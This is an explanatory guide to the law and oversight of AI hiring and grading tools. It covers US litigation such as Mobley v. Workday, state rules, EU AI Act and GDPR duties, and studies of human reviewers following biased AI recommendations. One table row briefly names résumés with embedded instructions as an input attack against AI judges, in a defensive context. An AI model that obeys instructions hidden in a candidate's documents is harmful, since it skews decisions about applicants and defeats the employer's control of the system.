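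According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that Workday was its customers' agent, since they seemed to have handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She found no support for calling Workday an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. On this reasoning, a vendor's risk probably grows as its customers delegate more of that traditional job to it. A vendor whose AI only asks the questions has taken over much less of the job than one whose AI rejects everyone below a cut-off.

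On May 16, 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. Workday suggested that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination" was no reason not to tell people about the case, according to People of Color in Tech (2026). Workday said the decision was preliminary and relied on allegations, not evidence.

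Several rulings followed in 2026. On March 6, the court ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss parts of an expanded complaint. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, argues that press reports overstated the order's significance. A judge considering a motion to dismiss decides whether the plaintiffs would have a legal claim if everything they allege were true, so denying the motion is not a finding that any of it is true.

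On May 29 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, explain that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. A vendor may therefore know how its tool treats different groups while its customers and their applicants don't. Before buying a tool, an employer should make sure the contract gives it the right to see the test results for its own jobs.

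On June 22 Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran the screening from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in the decisions, whether or not its customers are liable. Applicants in other states could benefit too, because the claims depend on where Workday acted. Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the software uses signs such as medical leave as a proxy for disability. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck out a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either.

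Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Federal appeals courts in Atlanta and Chicago had held in *Villarreal* (2016) and *Kleber* (2019) that only existing employees can bring such claims, so applicants' rights may depend on where they sue.

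None of these rulings establishes that Workday's software disadvantaged anyone because of age, race or disability. The plaintiffs still have to show which tools the employers used, how much those tools affected decisions, and how different groups fared. Workday can then try to show that its criteria were related to the jobs. Mobley's hundred rejections are weak evidence of discrimination by themselves, since one vendor's tools may repeat the same judgment for many employers. Among people in the pymetrics data who had applied to ten positions, Bommasani and colleagues found that the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. Repeated rejection can seriously harm someone looking for work, but it can happen without bias against any group.

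The case also doesn't relieve employers of responsibility. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, says in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that the legal risk falls on the hiring firm and not the vendor. After Lin's rulings, her claim about vendors looks doubtful, but hiring firms are still at risk, and a candidate may be able to sue both.

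### Are scores credit reports?

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* argue that Eightfold, which sells software that scores job applicants, must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Their theory does not require a difference between groups. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the question as whether such scores trigger the law's duties on consumer reports.

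The Fair Credit Reporting Act dates from 1970 and covers more than credit. A company that gathers or evaluates information about people and sells reports on them for use in hiring may count as a consumer reporting agency. An employer that buys such a report must first tell the candidate and get written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a description of her rights. She can then dispute mistakes, and the agency has to investigate.

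These rights would have helped Ines more than any bias audit. If her score and transcript counted as a consumer report, she would have received them before losing the job. She could have pointed out the wrong word, and the correction would have raised her score above the cut-off. She wouldn't have needed to belong to a disadvantaged group, or to find thousands of other candidates with the same problem.

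The theory is untested, and the case was still pending in October 2026. A vendor can answer that it only processes information for the employer and doesn't supply a report of its own. That answer is weaker if the vendor adds information from outside the candidate's application and interview. The act would also be hard to apply to an employer that runs its own AI judge, because no outside company would be reporting on anyone. Until a court decides, an employer that buys scores should ask its vendor what information goes into them. It could also show candidates their transcripts voluntarily.

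### Federal and state rules in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped supporting disparate impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give these claims low priority, arguing that fear of liability pushes employers to take race into account. The Office of Legal Counsel went further in its June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's selection guidelines, which Mills describes as an argument that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII.

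Neither document changes the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and it remains law unless Congress repeals it or the courts find it unconstitutional. The office's opinions guide federal agencies, but judges don't have to follow them. Private lawsuits can therefore continue, and for AI they were already the main threat. Even before the executive order, the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), though it did file a brief supporting Mobley. The main loss for candidates is the prospect of a federal agency using its money and legal powers to investigate a vendor on their behalf.

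States have moved in the other direction, each with its own rules.

- **Illinois:** Since January 2026 employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use zip codes as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic, and they must tell employees when they use AI. The state has postponed the detailed rules on notices, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).
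- **California:** Civil rights regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the records for four years. A further bill, SB 947, would stop employers from firing or disciplining workers by AI alone. Mills still listed it as awaiting the governor's signature on October 1, 2026. It is aimed at decisions about existing workers, so it matters less to an employer that only uses AI to interview applicants.
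- **Colorado:** A 2024 law requires reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in hiring and other important decisions. Legislators postponed its start to June 30, 2026, so an employer should check which version is in force before relying on a summary of the original.
- **Connecticut:** From October 2027 employers must tell candidates about tools that substantially influence a decision, including what data they analyse. The law doesn't require a bias audit, but courts may consider an employer's testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

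Connecticut's approach gives employers a reason to test and to disclose the results, because secret tests can't help them in court. The Workday ruling on privilege gives them a reason to route their tests through lawyers. An employer could do both by running routine tests whose results it is willing to disclose and getting separate legal advice about any problems they reveal. It should decide with a lawyer which results will be confidential before testing starts, since it may be too late afterwards.

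### Are mandatory audits worth having?

A single candidate can't see a pattern across applicants; Ines knows only that nobody called her back. Even Mobley's lawyers couldn't get Workday's own tests. A published audit gives candidates, journalists and regulators numbers they would otherwise have to sue for. It also makes employers ask whether they know the race and sex of their applicants, and whether their vendor has ever looked for a gap between groups. These benefits are modest, but audits cost little because one audit can serve all of a vendor's customers.

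Critics reply that the audits give employers unwarranted reassurance. Dunham describes companies that ask whether a tool has passed an audit, receive a report and ask nothing further. If the tools in the pymetrics data had advanced every group at the same rate as the most favoured one, roughly 40,000 more applications would have gone forward. Not all of these rejections were necessarily wrongful, but an audit of combined figures can miss a disparity of this size.

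The law may also push employers toward methods that nobody audits. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers avoided AI hiring tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. Avoiding these tools protects candidates only if the methods that replace them are fairer. The recruiters in Avery and colleagues' experiment drew up less diverse shortlists than the AI did, but New York doesn't require impact ratios for recruiters who work without AI.

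The critics are right about the current audits, but their evidence supports improving audits more than abolishing them. The most useful change would be to require employers that use AI scores but consider themselves exempt to explain why publicly. Outsiders could then tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The city could also require ratios for each type of job, calculated at the cut-off the employer uses, and a new audit whenever the model changes. Adding age to the audits would be fairly easy, since employers could calculate selection rates from dates of birth collected separately from the application. Disability would still need the direct testing described earlier.

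Without waiting for the city to act, an employer can send the auditor its own cut-off score and a list of jobs, and ask for the extra ratios along with the required ones. For jobs with few applicants, the auditor can combine several rounds of hiring. If the vendor refuses to supply data by job, the employer can't check the results a court would examine, and it should probably buy another tool.

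## Meeting the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements

New York's law requires an annual audit for bias. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties on bias, accuracy, record-keeping, security and human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include most AI judges in hiring and formal education. The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, but a ban on emotion recognition and limits on fully automated decisions already apply.

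The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. An employer that buys an AI judge is normally just the deployer, but one that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to score candidates also becomes the provider. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the chatbot's maker doesn't have to cooperate with the employer if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its product into a high-risk system.

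### Which uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. In education, there are four: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting forbidden behaviour during tests. In employment, they include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, and making decisions about promotion or dismissal.

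The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) is the most detailed guide to the list. Under the draft, a system evaluates candidates if its output appreciably influences the decision, even if a person makes it. An employer therefore can't avoid the high-risk class by cutting a score's weight from 40% to a third, as it apparently can in New York. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the class either, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

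The guidelines aren't binding. A companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), so anyone relying on an example below should check that the final version still includes it.

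### The exemption, and why profiling removes it

A system on the list can still be exempt if it doesn't materially influence decisions. It has to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews
- improve finished human work, for example by correcting ambiguous wording in an exam that a teacher has written
- look for patterns or deviations in past human decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing those decisions
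- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating application documents.

A system loses the exemption if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as how well she is likely to perform at work. The exemption is for clerical work, and judging a person isn't clerical, even when it is a small part of the process. For example, a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions can be exempt if it searches anonymised records, but not if it evaluates individual recruiters. An employer that wants software to check its recruiters' consistency should therefore anonymise the records first.

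The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. Before putting the system on the market, it has to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, where a deployer can look it up. A national authority can later overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules.

One example in the European Commission's draft is hard to reconcile with the profiling rule. A supervisor in an online exam suspects a student of cheating, and an AI system compares the student's typing and mouse movements with known cases of cheating. The draft exempts the system on the grounds that it only improves the supervisor's finished work. But the supervisor hasn't decided anything yet, and the system is evaluating the student's behaviour, which looks like profiling. Given how often such flags may be wrong, a school would be unwise to rely on this exemption.

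### Three systems classified

An AI interviewer that asks fixed questions and gives a recruiter the transcript, without scoring anything, is probably exempt from the high-risk requirements. None of the examples in the Commission's draft matches it exactly, but the closest, software that processes text and speech in university applications, is exempt as preparatory. The exemption is less clear if the interviewer chooses its own follow-up questions, because it then has to judge whether each answer was good enough. It would almost certainly lose the exemption if it also labelled passages as more or less useful, which the draft treats as a value judgment.

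The exemption also no longer applies if the transcript goes to an AI judge. The Commission treats linked components as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The speech software that wrote "day" in Ines's transcript would therefore be part of a high-risk system, even though New York's rule exempts transcription.

An AI interviewer that scores applicants is easy to classify. The draft classifies a system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers, and ranks the applicants to decide who gets an interview, as high-risk with no exemption. Such a system also profiles candidates, so calling the score "preparatory" wouldn't exempt it.

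Whether an essay grader is high-risk depends on how its marks are used. It is high-risk if they count towards a final grade or qualification, even if they are given during the year. New Jersey's scoring engine would presumably be high-risk in Europe if its scores affected pupils' progress. Software that only gives feedback on practice essays is not high-risk unless teachers are meant to use its reports when they set grades. A calculator that averages marks for a teacher is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task.

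### What the provider must do

| Duty | What the provider must do | Example for an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable harms, including from misuse, and test the system against measures chosen in advance | Recruiters may treat a score as final |
| Data | Use relevant and representative data with as few errors as possible, and examine it for bias | Test recordings include the accents of real applicants |
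| Documentation | Describe the design, tests and limits before release, and keep the file for ten years | Test results for each version |
| Logging | Make the system record events automatically | Which model and prompt produced a 13 |
| Accuracy and security | Declare the system's accuracy and protect it against inputs designed to cause errors | Résumés with embedded instructions |
| Human oversight | Give people the means to supervise and overrule the system | A recruiter can reverse a rejection |

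These duties cover most of the faults that a New York audit misses, but they are less precise than they look. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a provider could declare that its judge ranks one in five pairs of candidates wrongly and still argue that this accuracy is appropriate for the system's purpose. The logging rule doesn't clearly require a hiring system to keep the recording or transcript behind each score. Without them, the log could show which model gave Ines a 13 but not that the transcript was wrong. An employer should ask for recordings and transcripts in its contract.

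The data rules may also be lighter for LLM judges than for trained engines, because they apply only to the test data when a system is developed without training a model. A company that only writes a prompt for somebody else's LLM could argue that its product falls into this category. It would still need to know a good deal about the LLM, and the Act requires a written agreement with the LLM's supplier on the information and technical access the company will get.

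Testing for bias often requires sensitive data that European employers hesitate to collect, such as ethnicity or disability. The European Union's 2026 amendments let deployers as well as providers process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data won't do, then restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or no longer need it. A name-swap test comes first because it uses invented identities. Comparing selection rates by ethnicity requires real applicants' data, which employers can now collect for this purpose, though the new rule doesn't require them to.

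Before release, the provider must also set up a quality management system, assess its own compliance, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark, and register the system. After release, it must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

### What the deployer must do

1. Before use, an employer tells workers' representatives and affected staff about any high-risk system it will use on its workers. A public body, or a private one that provides a public service such as education, also assesses the system's impact on fundamental rights. The assessment covers who is affected, how they could come to harm, who will oversee the system, and how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the national authority and may reuse parts of its data protection assessment.
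2. It assigns oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do the job.
3. It follows the provider's instructions and, as far as it controls the input, makes sure that the input is relevant and representative. An employer that adds a noisy phone line to a system tested on studio recordings could fail here.
4. It tells candidates that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.
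5. It monitors the system, keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, and tells the provider about problems. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it stops using it and informs the provider and the authority.

Ines's employer is a private company, so it wouldn't need the fundamental rights assessment. It would almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, which EU law already requires for large-scale automated evaluation of people. A state school would need both if its grader is high-risk.

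Six months is also rather short for a hiring dispute. A candidate may not learn that an AI scored her until much later, and by then the employer may have deleted the evidence. Data protection law limits how long the employer can keep it, but the need to answer a complaint can justify keeping it longer.

### What Article 14 requires of the overseer

Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to do five things.

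| The overseer must be able to | For Ines's recruiter, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | Knowing how often the speech software mishears words on phone calls |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Practising on cases where a convincing score was wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a 13 and a 14 may come from two runs on one transcript |
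| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Advancing Ines without a manager's permission |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Halting all rejections when the same transcription error turns up in several calls |

By this standard, the recruiter's screen looks poor, because it didn't show that a one-point difference was within the normal variation between runs. He also didn't have time to consider every candidate, although he could advance any of them.

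The Act has no rule that would have given him more time. It doesn't set how many cases a person must read or how long to spend on each. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, and not for rejecting a candidate. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, since people can know about a bias and still have it. Whether overseers correct an AI's errors in practice depends on how an organisation arranges its reviews.

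Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a person to make every decision, so a high-risk system may reject candidates automatically as long as somebody can supervise and stop it. Data protection law limits automatic rejections more strictly.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. A December 2023 ruling, *SCHUFA*, makes it doubtful that merely having a recruiter at the end of the process takes it outside this rule.

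A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She demanded to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A different ruling would have left a gap, because the lender knew little about how the score was calculated, and the agency, which did know, would have owed her nothing under the rule on automated decisions.

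The case concerned credit, but its reasoning isn't specific to loans. If a vendor scores candidates and employers almost never call anyone with a low score, the vendor may be making automated decisions even though each employer has a recruiter. The problem is simpler when an employer runs its own AI judge, because a recruiter who only passes on the system's verdicts adds no real human decision, and Ines's recruiter made none about her.

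The GDPR permits solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Necessity is hard to argue when other employers fill similar jobs with human review, and legal authorisation requires a specific law. Consent is a weak basis because an applicant who needs the job isn't very free to refuse. Even where an employer can rely on contract or consent, the candidate may demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. She also has a right to an explanation, which raises further practical problems discussed under appeals.

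The safest course is for people to make the decisions themselves, as the recruiters did at PSG. If an employer uses scores, the record of how often its recruiters overrule them becomes legal evidence. No court has set a threshold, but if recruiters overrule the score in only one case out of 200, the employer will have trouble showing that they made the decisions themselves.

### What applies now, and what the delay changed

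| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Already in force (GDPR) | Limits on solely automated decisions |
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education; duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

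The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them by 16 months. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 on 16 June, with 174 abstentions. Angene (2026), in *The Digital AI Omnibus*, reports that the EU's member states gave their final approval on 29 June and that the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

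The ban on emotion recognition was not postponed. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists it among the prohibitions in effect since February 2025, and the Commission's guidance on prohibited practices applies it to recruitment too. The ban covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, except those used for medical or safety reasons. An AI interviewer that rates a candidate's enthusiasm from her tone of voice is therefore illegal, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

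The European Commission doesn't count typed text as biometric data, so the ban probably doesn't cover an AI judge that looks for enthusiasm in the text of a transcript alone, though the judge will still be high-risk. But a transcript may be an even worse guide to enthusiasm than a voice, so an employer that wants to score enthusiasm first needs evidence that it predicts good work.

The provider must disclose that a system is an AI unless this is obvious. The Commission published guidance on this duty in July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). PSG's interviewer, which identified itself as an AI, would meet the duty. The literacy duty became weaker in 2026. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

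### Systems already on the market

A high-risk system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. The European Union's amending law applies this exemption to a system's type and model, not to each copy, so a vendor that sold one customer an AI judge in November 2027 could still sell the same design in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties. The exemption also covers deployers, so those customers might have no duty under the Act to appoint competent overseers or tell candidates about the system. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

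Nobody yet knows which changes will count as significant. There is a strong case for counting the replacement of the LLM inside an AI judge, since every model change that Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores. But if it does count, a vendor has a reason to keep an old model it knows is worse. An employer can avoid this problem by including a contract term that requires the system to comply from December 2027, however old it is.

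### Was the delay justified?

The main argument for the delay is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirements, but without one it must work out for itself what counts as adequate accuracy or logging. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. Many countries had also been slow to set up their enforcement authorities. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Commission believes the new dates will help get standards and other support in place before the rules start.

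But the delay leaves candidates without the protections for another 16 months while employers and schools buy these systems. Some candidates will wait much longer, because the exception for existing systems now covers any system that reaches the market before December 2027. Even with the extra time, the standards may not be ready, given the deadlines already missed.

There is a good case for delaying providers' technical duties, but a much weaker one for delaying deployers' duties. An employer doesn't need a European standard to tell Ines that an AI will score her, or to name a trained recruiter who can overrule the score. Legislators could have kept the 2026 date for those duties and postponed only the technical requirements. An employer can still adopt the deployer duties voluntarily, and would then learn how much time real oversight takes before the law requires it.

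### Broader duties, weaker outside checks

The Act covers far more of what can go wrong than New York's audit law does. An AI judge that gave random scores could pass a New York audit, but its provider would struggle to document, as the Act requires, that the judge is accurate enough for its purpose. The Act also covers manipulation, and it applies to age and disability as well as race and sex, because providers have to consider risks to all fundamental rights. Its fines are much larger than New York's. Breaches of the high-risk duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

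But for hiring and education, providers assess their own systems. According to the EU's amending law, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves an outside assessor. New York, by contrast, requires an independent auditor and public results. In the EU, providers put detailed test results in a technical file that authorities can demand but the public can't. Candidates can complain to the national authority, and equality bodies can obtain documents through it, but someone first has to suspect a problem.

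Self-assessment can work if authorities inspect the files often enough that providers expect it. New York relied on complaints instead, and that approach failed. Until Europe's authorities have an enforcement record to judge, a deployer shouldn't treat the CE mark as proof that an AI judge works for its own candidates. The deployer can run its own validation plan, hire an independent auditor and publish the results by group without waiting for December 2027.

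## Organising human review of AI judgments

A human reviewer protects candidates only if she notices when the AI is wrong, and in experiments people often passed on the AI's bias. The EU's AI Act relies on human overseers to catch an AI judge's mistakes, and vendors often reassure customers that a recruiter makes the final decision. In a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

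### Following a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 jobs, half of them well paid, such as construction manager, and half badly paid, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants saw five male candidates and had four minutes to choose three for interview. Two White candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the fifth therefore had to choose either mostly White or mostly non-White candidates.

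The first round had no AI. In the other three, participants saw recommendations that the researchers had set in advance. One round was balanced, one was moderately biased and one was completely one-sided. The moderate bias either matched the bias the researchers had measured in real language models or reversed it.

The table shows how often the AI's recommendations favoured White candidates, followed by how often participants chose a White majority.

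| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI / people | Badly paid jobs: AI / people |
|---|---|---|
| None | – / 49% | – / 41% |
| Balanced | 50% / 49% | 50% / 54% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% / 75% | 77% / 70% |
| Moderately anti-White | 26% / 25% | 24% / 23% |
| Only White candidates | 100% / 90% | 100% / 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 0% / 9% | 0% / 14% |

People reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the extreme bias only slightly. This result is less bad than it looks, because the four good candidates were about equal and participants lost nothing by following the AI. The experiment doesn't show that people would follow an AI in choosing a clearly worse candidate. But many real applicants are close in quality, and a biased AI could decide which of them advance without any reviewer making an obvious mistake.

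Reviewers also can't easily see this kind of bias, since it only shows up across many decisions. The name-swap and selection-rate tests are much better at finding it.

Wilson and colleagues recruited the participants online. Most were not professional recruiters, although hiring experience made no clear difference. In 15% of the original rounds, participants chose the unqualified man, whom the AI never recommended. Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds from the analysis, but these choices suggest that some people read five résumés poorly in four minutes.

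### What reduced the effect

University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés instead of afterwards. The test measures how closely people associate race with social status by timing how quickly they sort words and pictures.

That overstates how well the remedy works. Taking the test first changed how participants treated well-paid and badly paid jobs, but the analysis didn't show that it made them less likely to follow the AI. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. When the choice was between White and Asian candidates, the change came from participants choosing fewer Asian candidates for badly paid jobs. An employer could try such a test in training, since it takes about five minutes, but shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

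Distrusting the AI didn't reliably help either. Participants who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-White ones. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when the extreme bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted them. Training should therefore include biases that reviewers wouldn't expect.

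### Overriding the AI without improving on it

An experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found much less obedience. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, using the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The applicants were real people who had already added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked those who had done well.

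One group had no AI. A second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Without AI they had favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men and led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices equally in all three groups (no AI, fair AI and generic AI).

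Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an AI's advice, rather than automation bias. Their result probably differs from Wilson and colleagues' partly because of the task. In their experiment, the applicants differed in visible ways, money was at stake, and the professionals had stated their preferences before seeing any applicants. But the biased AI changed choices in both experiments, so a reviewer who often disagrees with an AI can still pass on its bias.

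Disagreeing with the AI also didn't improve the professionals' decisions. Most of them would have earned more by always following either AI, including the discriminatory one. But an employer can't simply follow a discriminatory AI, because discrimination is illegal even when it helps to predict performance. It needs reviewers who can correct the bias and keep the useful part of the advice, and these reviewers mostly did neither.

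People can also override an AI for a plausible but mistaken reason. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which people saw an AI's guesses about whether someone was a teacher or a professor. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a guess when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she", because they suspected gender bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

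### Reviewing recommendations on a Danish job site

Recruiters did improve on an AI's list in a much larger study of real work. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. For each vacancy, an AI first recommends 100 candidates. The recruiter can go through that list and then search manually, or skip the list and only search manually.

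Kaya and Bogers use a fairness ratio that, like the impact ratio, divides the share of available women whom recruiters contact by the corresponding share of available men. To measure the AI alone, they calculated what the ratio would be if Jobindex automatically contacted the AI's top recommendations.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, without review | 0.699 |
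| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters searching manually, having skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters searching manually after going through the list | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters used the list and then searched | 0.854 |

Review raised the ratio from the AI's 0.699 to 0.791, closing about 30% of the AI's gap from equality, but this was still slightly below the 0.813 for manual searching. Kaya and Bogers don't report whether the difference between review and manual searching is statistically significant, and the ratios varied a lot from month to month. The improvement over the AI's ratio is more convincing. The AI's own ratio was 0.710 on the vacancies where recruiters used the list, so differences between vacancies explain little of it.

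The best results came when recruiters used the AI's list and then looked for other people. The extra search can find candidates the AI left out, which is impossible if recruiters only remove people from the list. But seeing the list may not have made the later searches fairer. Recruiters chose which lists to use, partly based on the job's difficulty and industry, so the jobs for which they searched without AI may have been ones where men were easier to find. Randomly assigning vacancies to be searched with or without the AI's list would have settled this.

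A higher ratio also doesn't always mean a better decision, because the calculation covers everyone with an available CV, whether or not they were qualified for the job. A list for an electrician's job, for example, will usually contain more men. But women were under-represented in 85% of job categories even when compared only with men in the same category, which is harder to explain by differences in qualifications. Candidates were no less likely to respond positively when the ratio was higher, but Jobindex, where Kaya works, doesn't know who got hired.

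### Explanations that persuade the reviewer

Many systems show reviewers a written reason for each score, on the theory that this helps them spot mistakes. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written explanation.

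Explanations made evaluators more likely to follow the AI, especially when it recommended rejection, but didn't improve their decisions. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in a newer version of the research, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. Explanations led evaluators to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced.

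The proposals came from a competition for social projects, so the effect may be different for job applicants. But the AI judge's remark that Ines's preventive step was "unclear" is the kind of explanation that could discourage a recruiter from checking. A link to the moment in the recording would be more useful, because he could hear her say "bay". The employer can still store the full explanation and show it to the recruiter after he has recorded his own judgment.

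### Arranging the review

**Reviewers should score a candidate before they see the AI's score**, so that it can't influence their first judgment. None of these experiments compared scoring before and after seeing the AI's score, so they don't show how much this helps, but it removes the most direct cause of automation bias. The software should lock the reviewer's first score, then reveal the AI's. The reviewer may change her score if she gives a reason, and the employer keeps both her original and revised scores. If the reviewer's and the AI's scores lead to different outcomes, a second person who has seen neither can decide.

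Blind review of every candidate would use up most of the time the AI saves. An employer that can't spare that time could use blind review only for candidates near the cut-off and a random sample of the others.

**Reviewers should have enough time.** Wilson and colleagues gave participants about a minute per qualified résumé because real recruiters work under similar pressure. At Jobindex, women did better as the steps required more attention. On the AI's list, the ratio was 0.650 among candidates whom recruiters saw, 0.743 among those whose details they opened, and 0.791 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny made the choices fairer, though recruiters may also have been looking for different things at each step.

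The employer can realistically estimate how long reviews will take by timing the experts in the validation plan. If they need 15 minutes to judge a case properly, a reviewer with ten hours can judge 40 cases. Giving her 200 would leave three minutes for each, which is shorter than many interview recordings. If time is short, the employer should have fewer cases reviewed thoroughly and state openly that nobody has reviewed the rest. It should also log whether reviewers open the transcript or recording, since the recruiters at micro1 seldom did.

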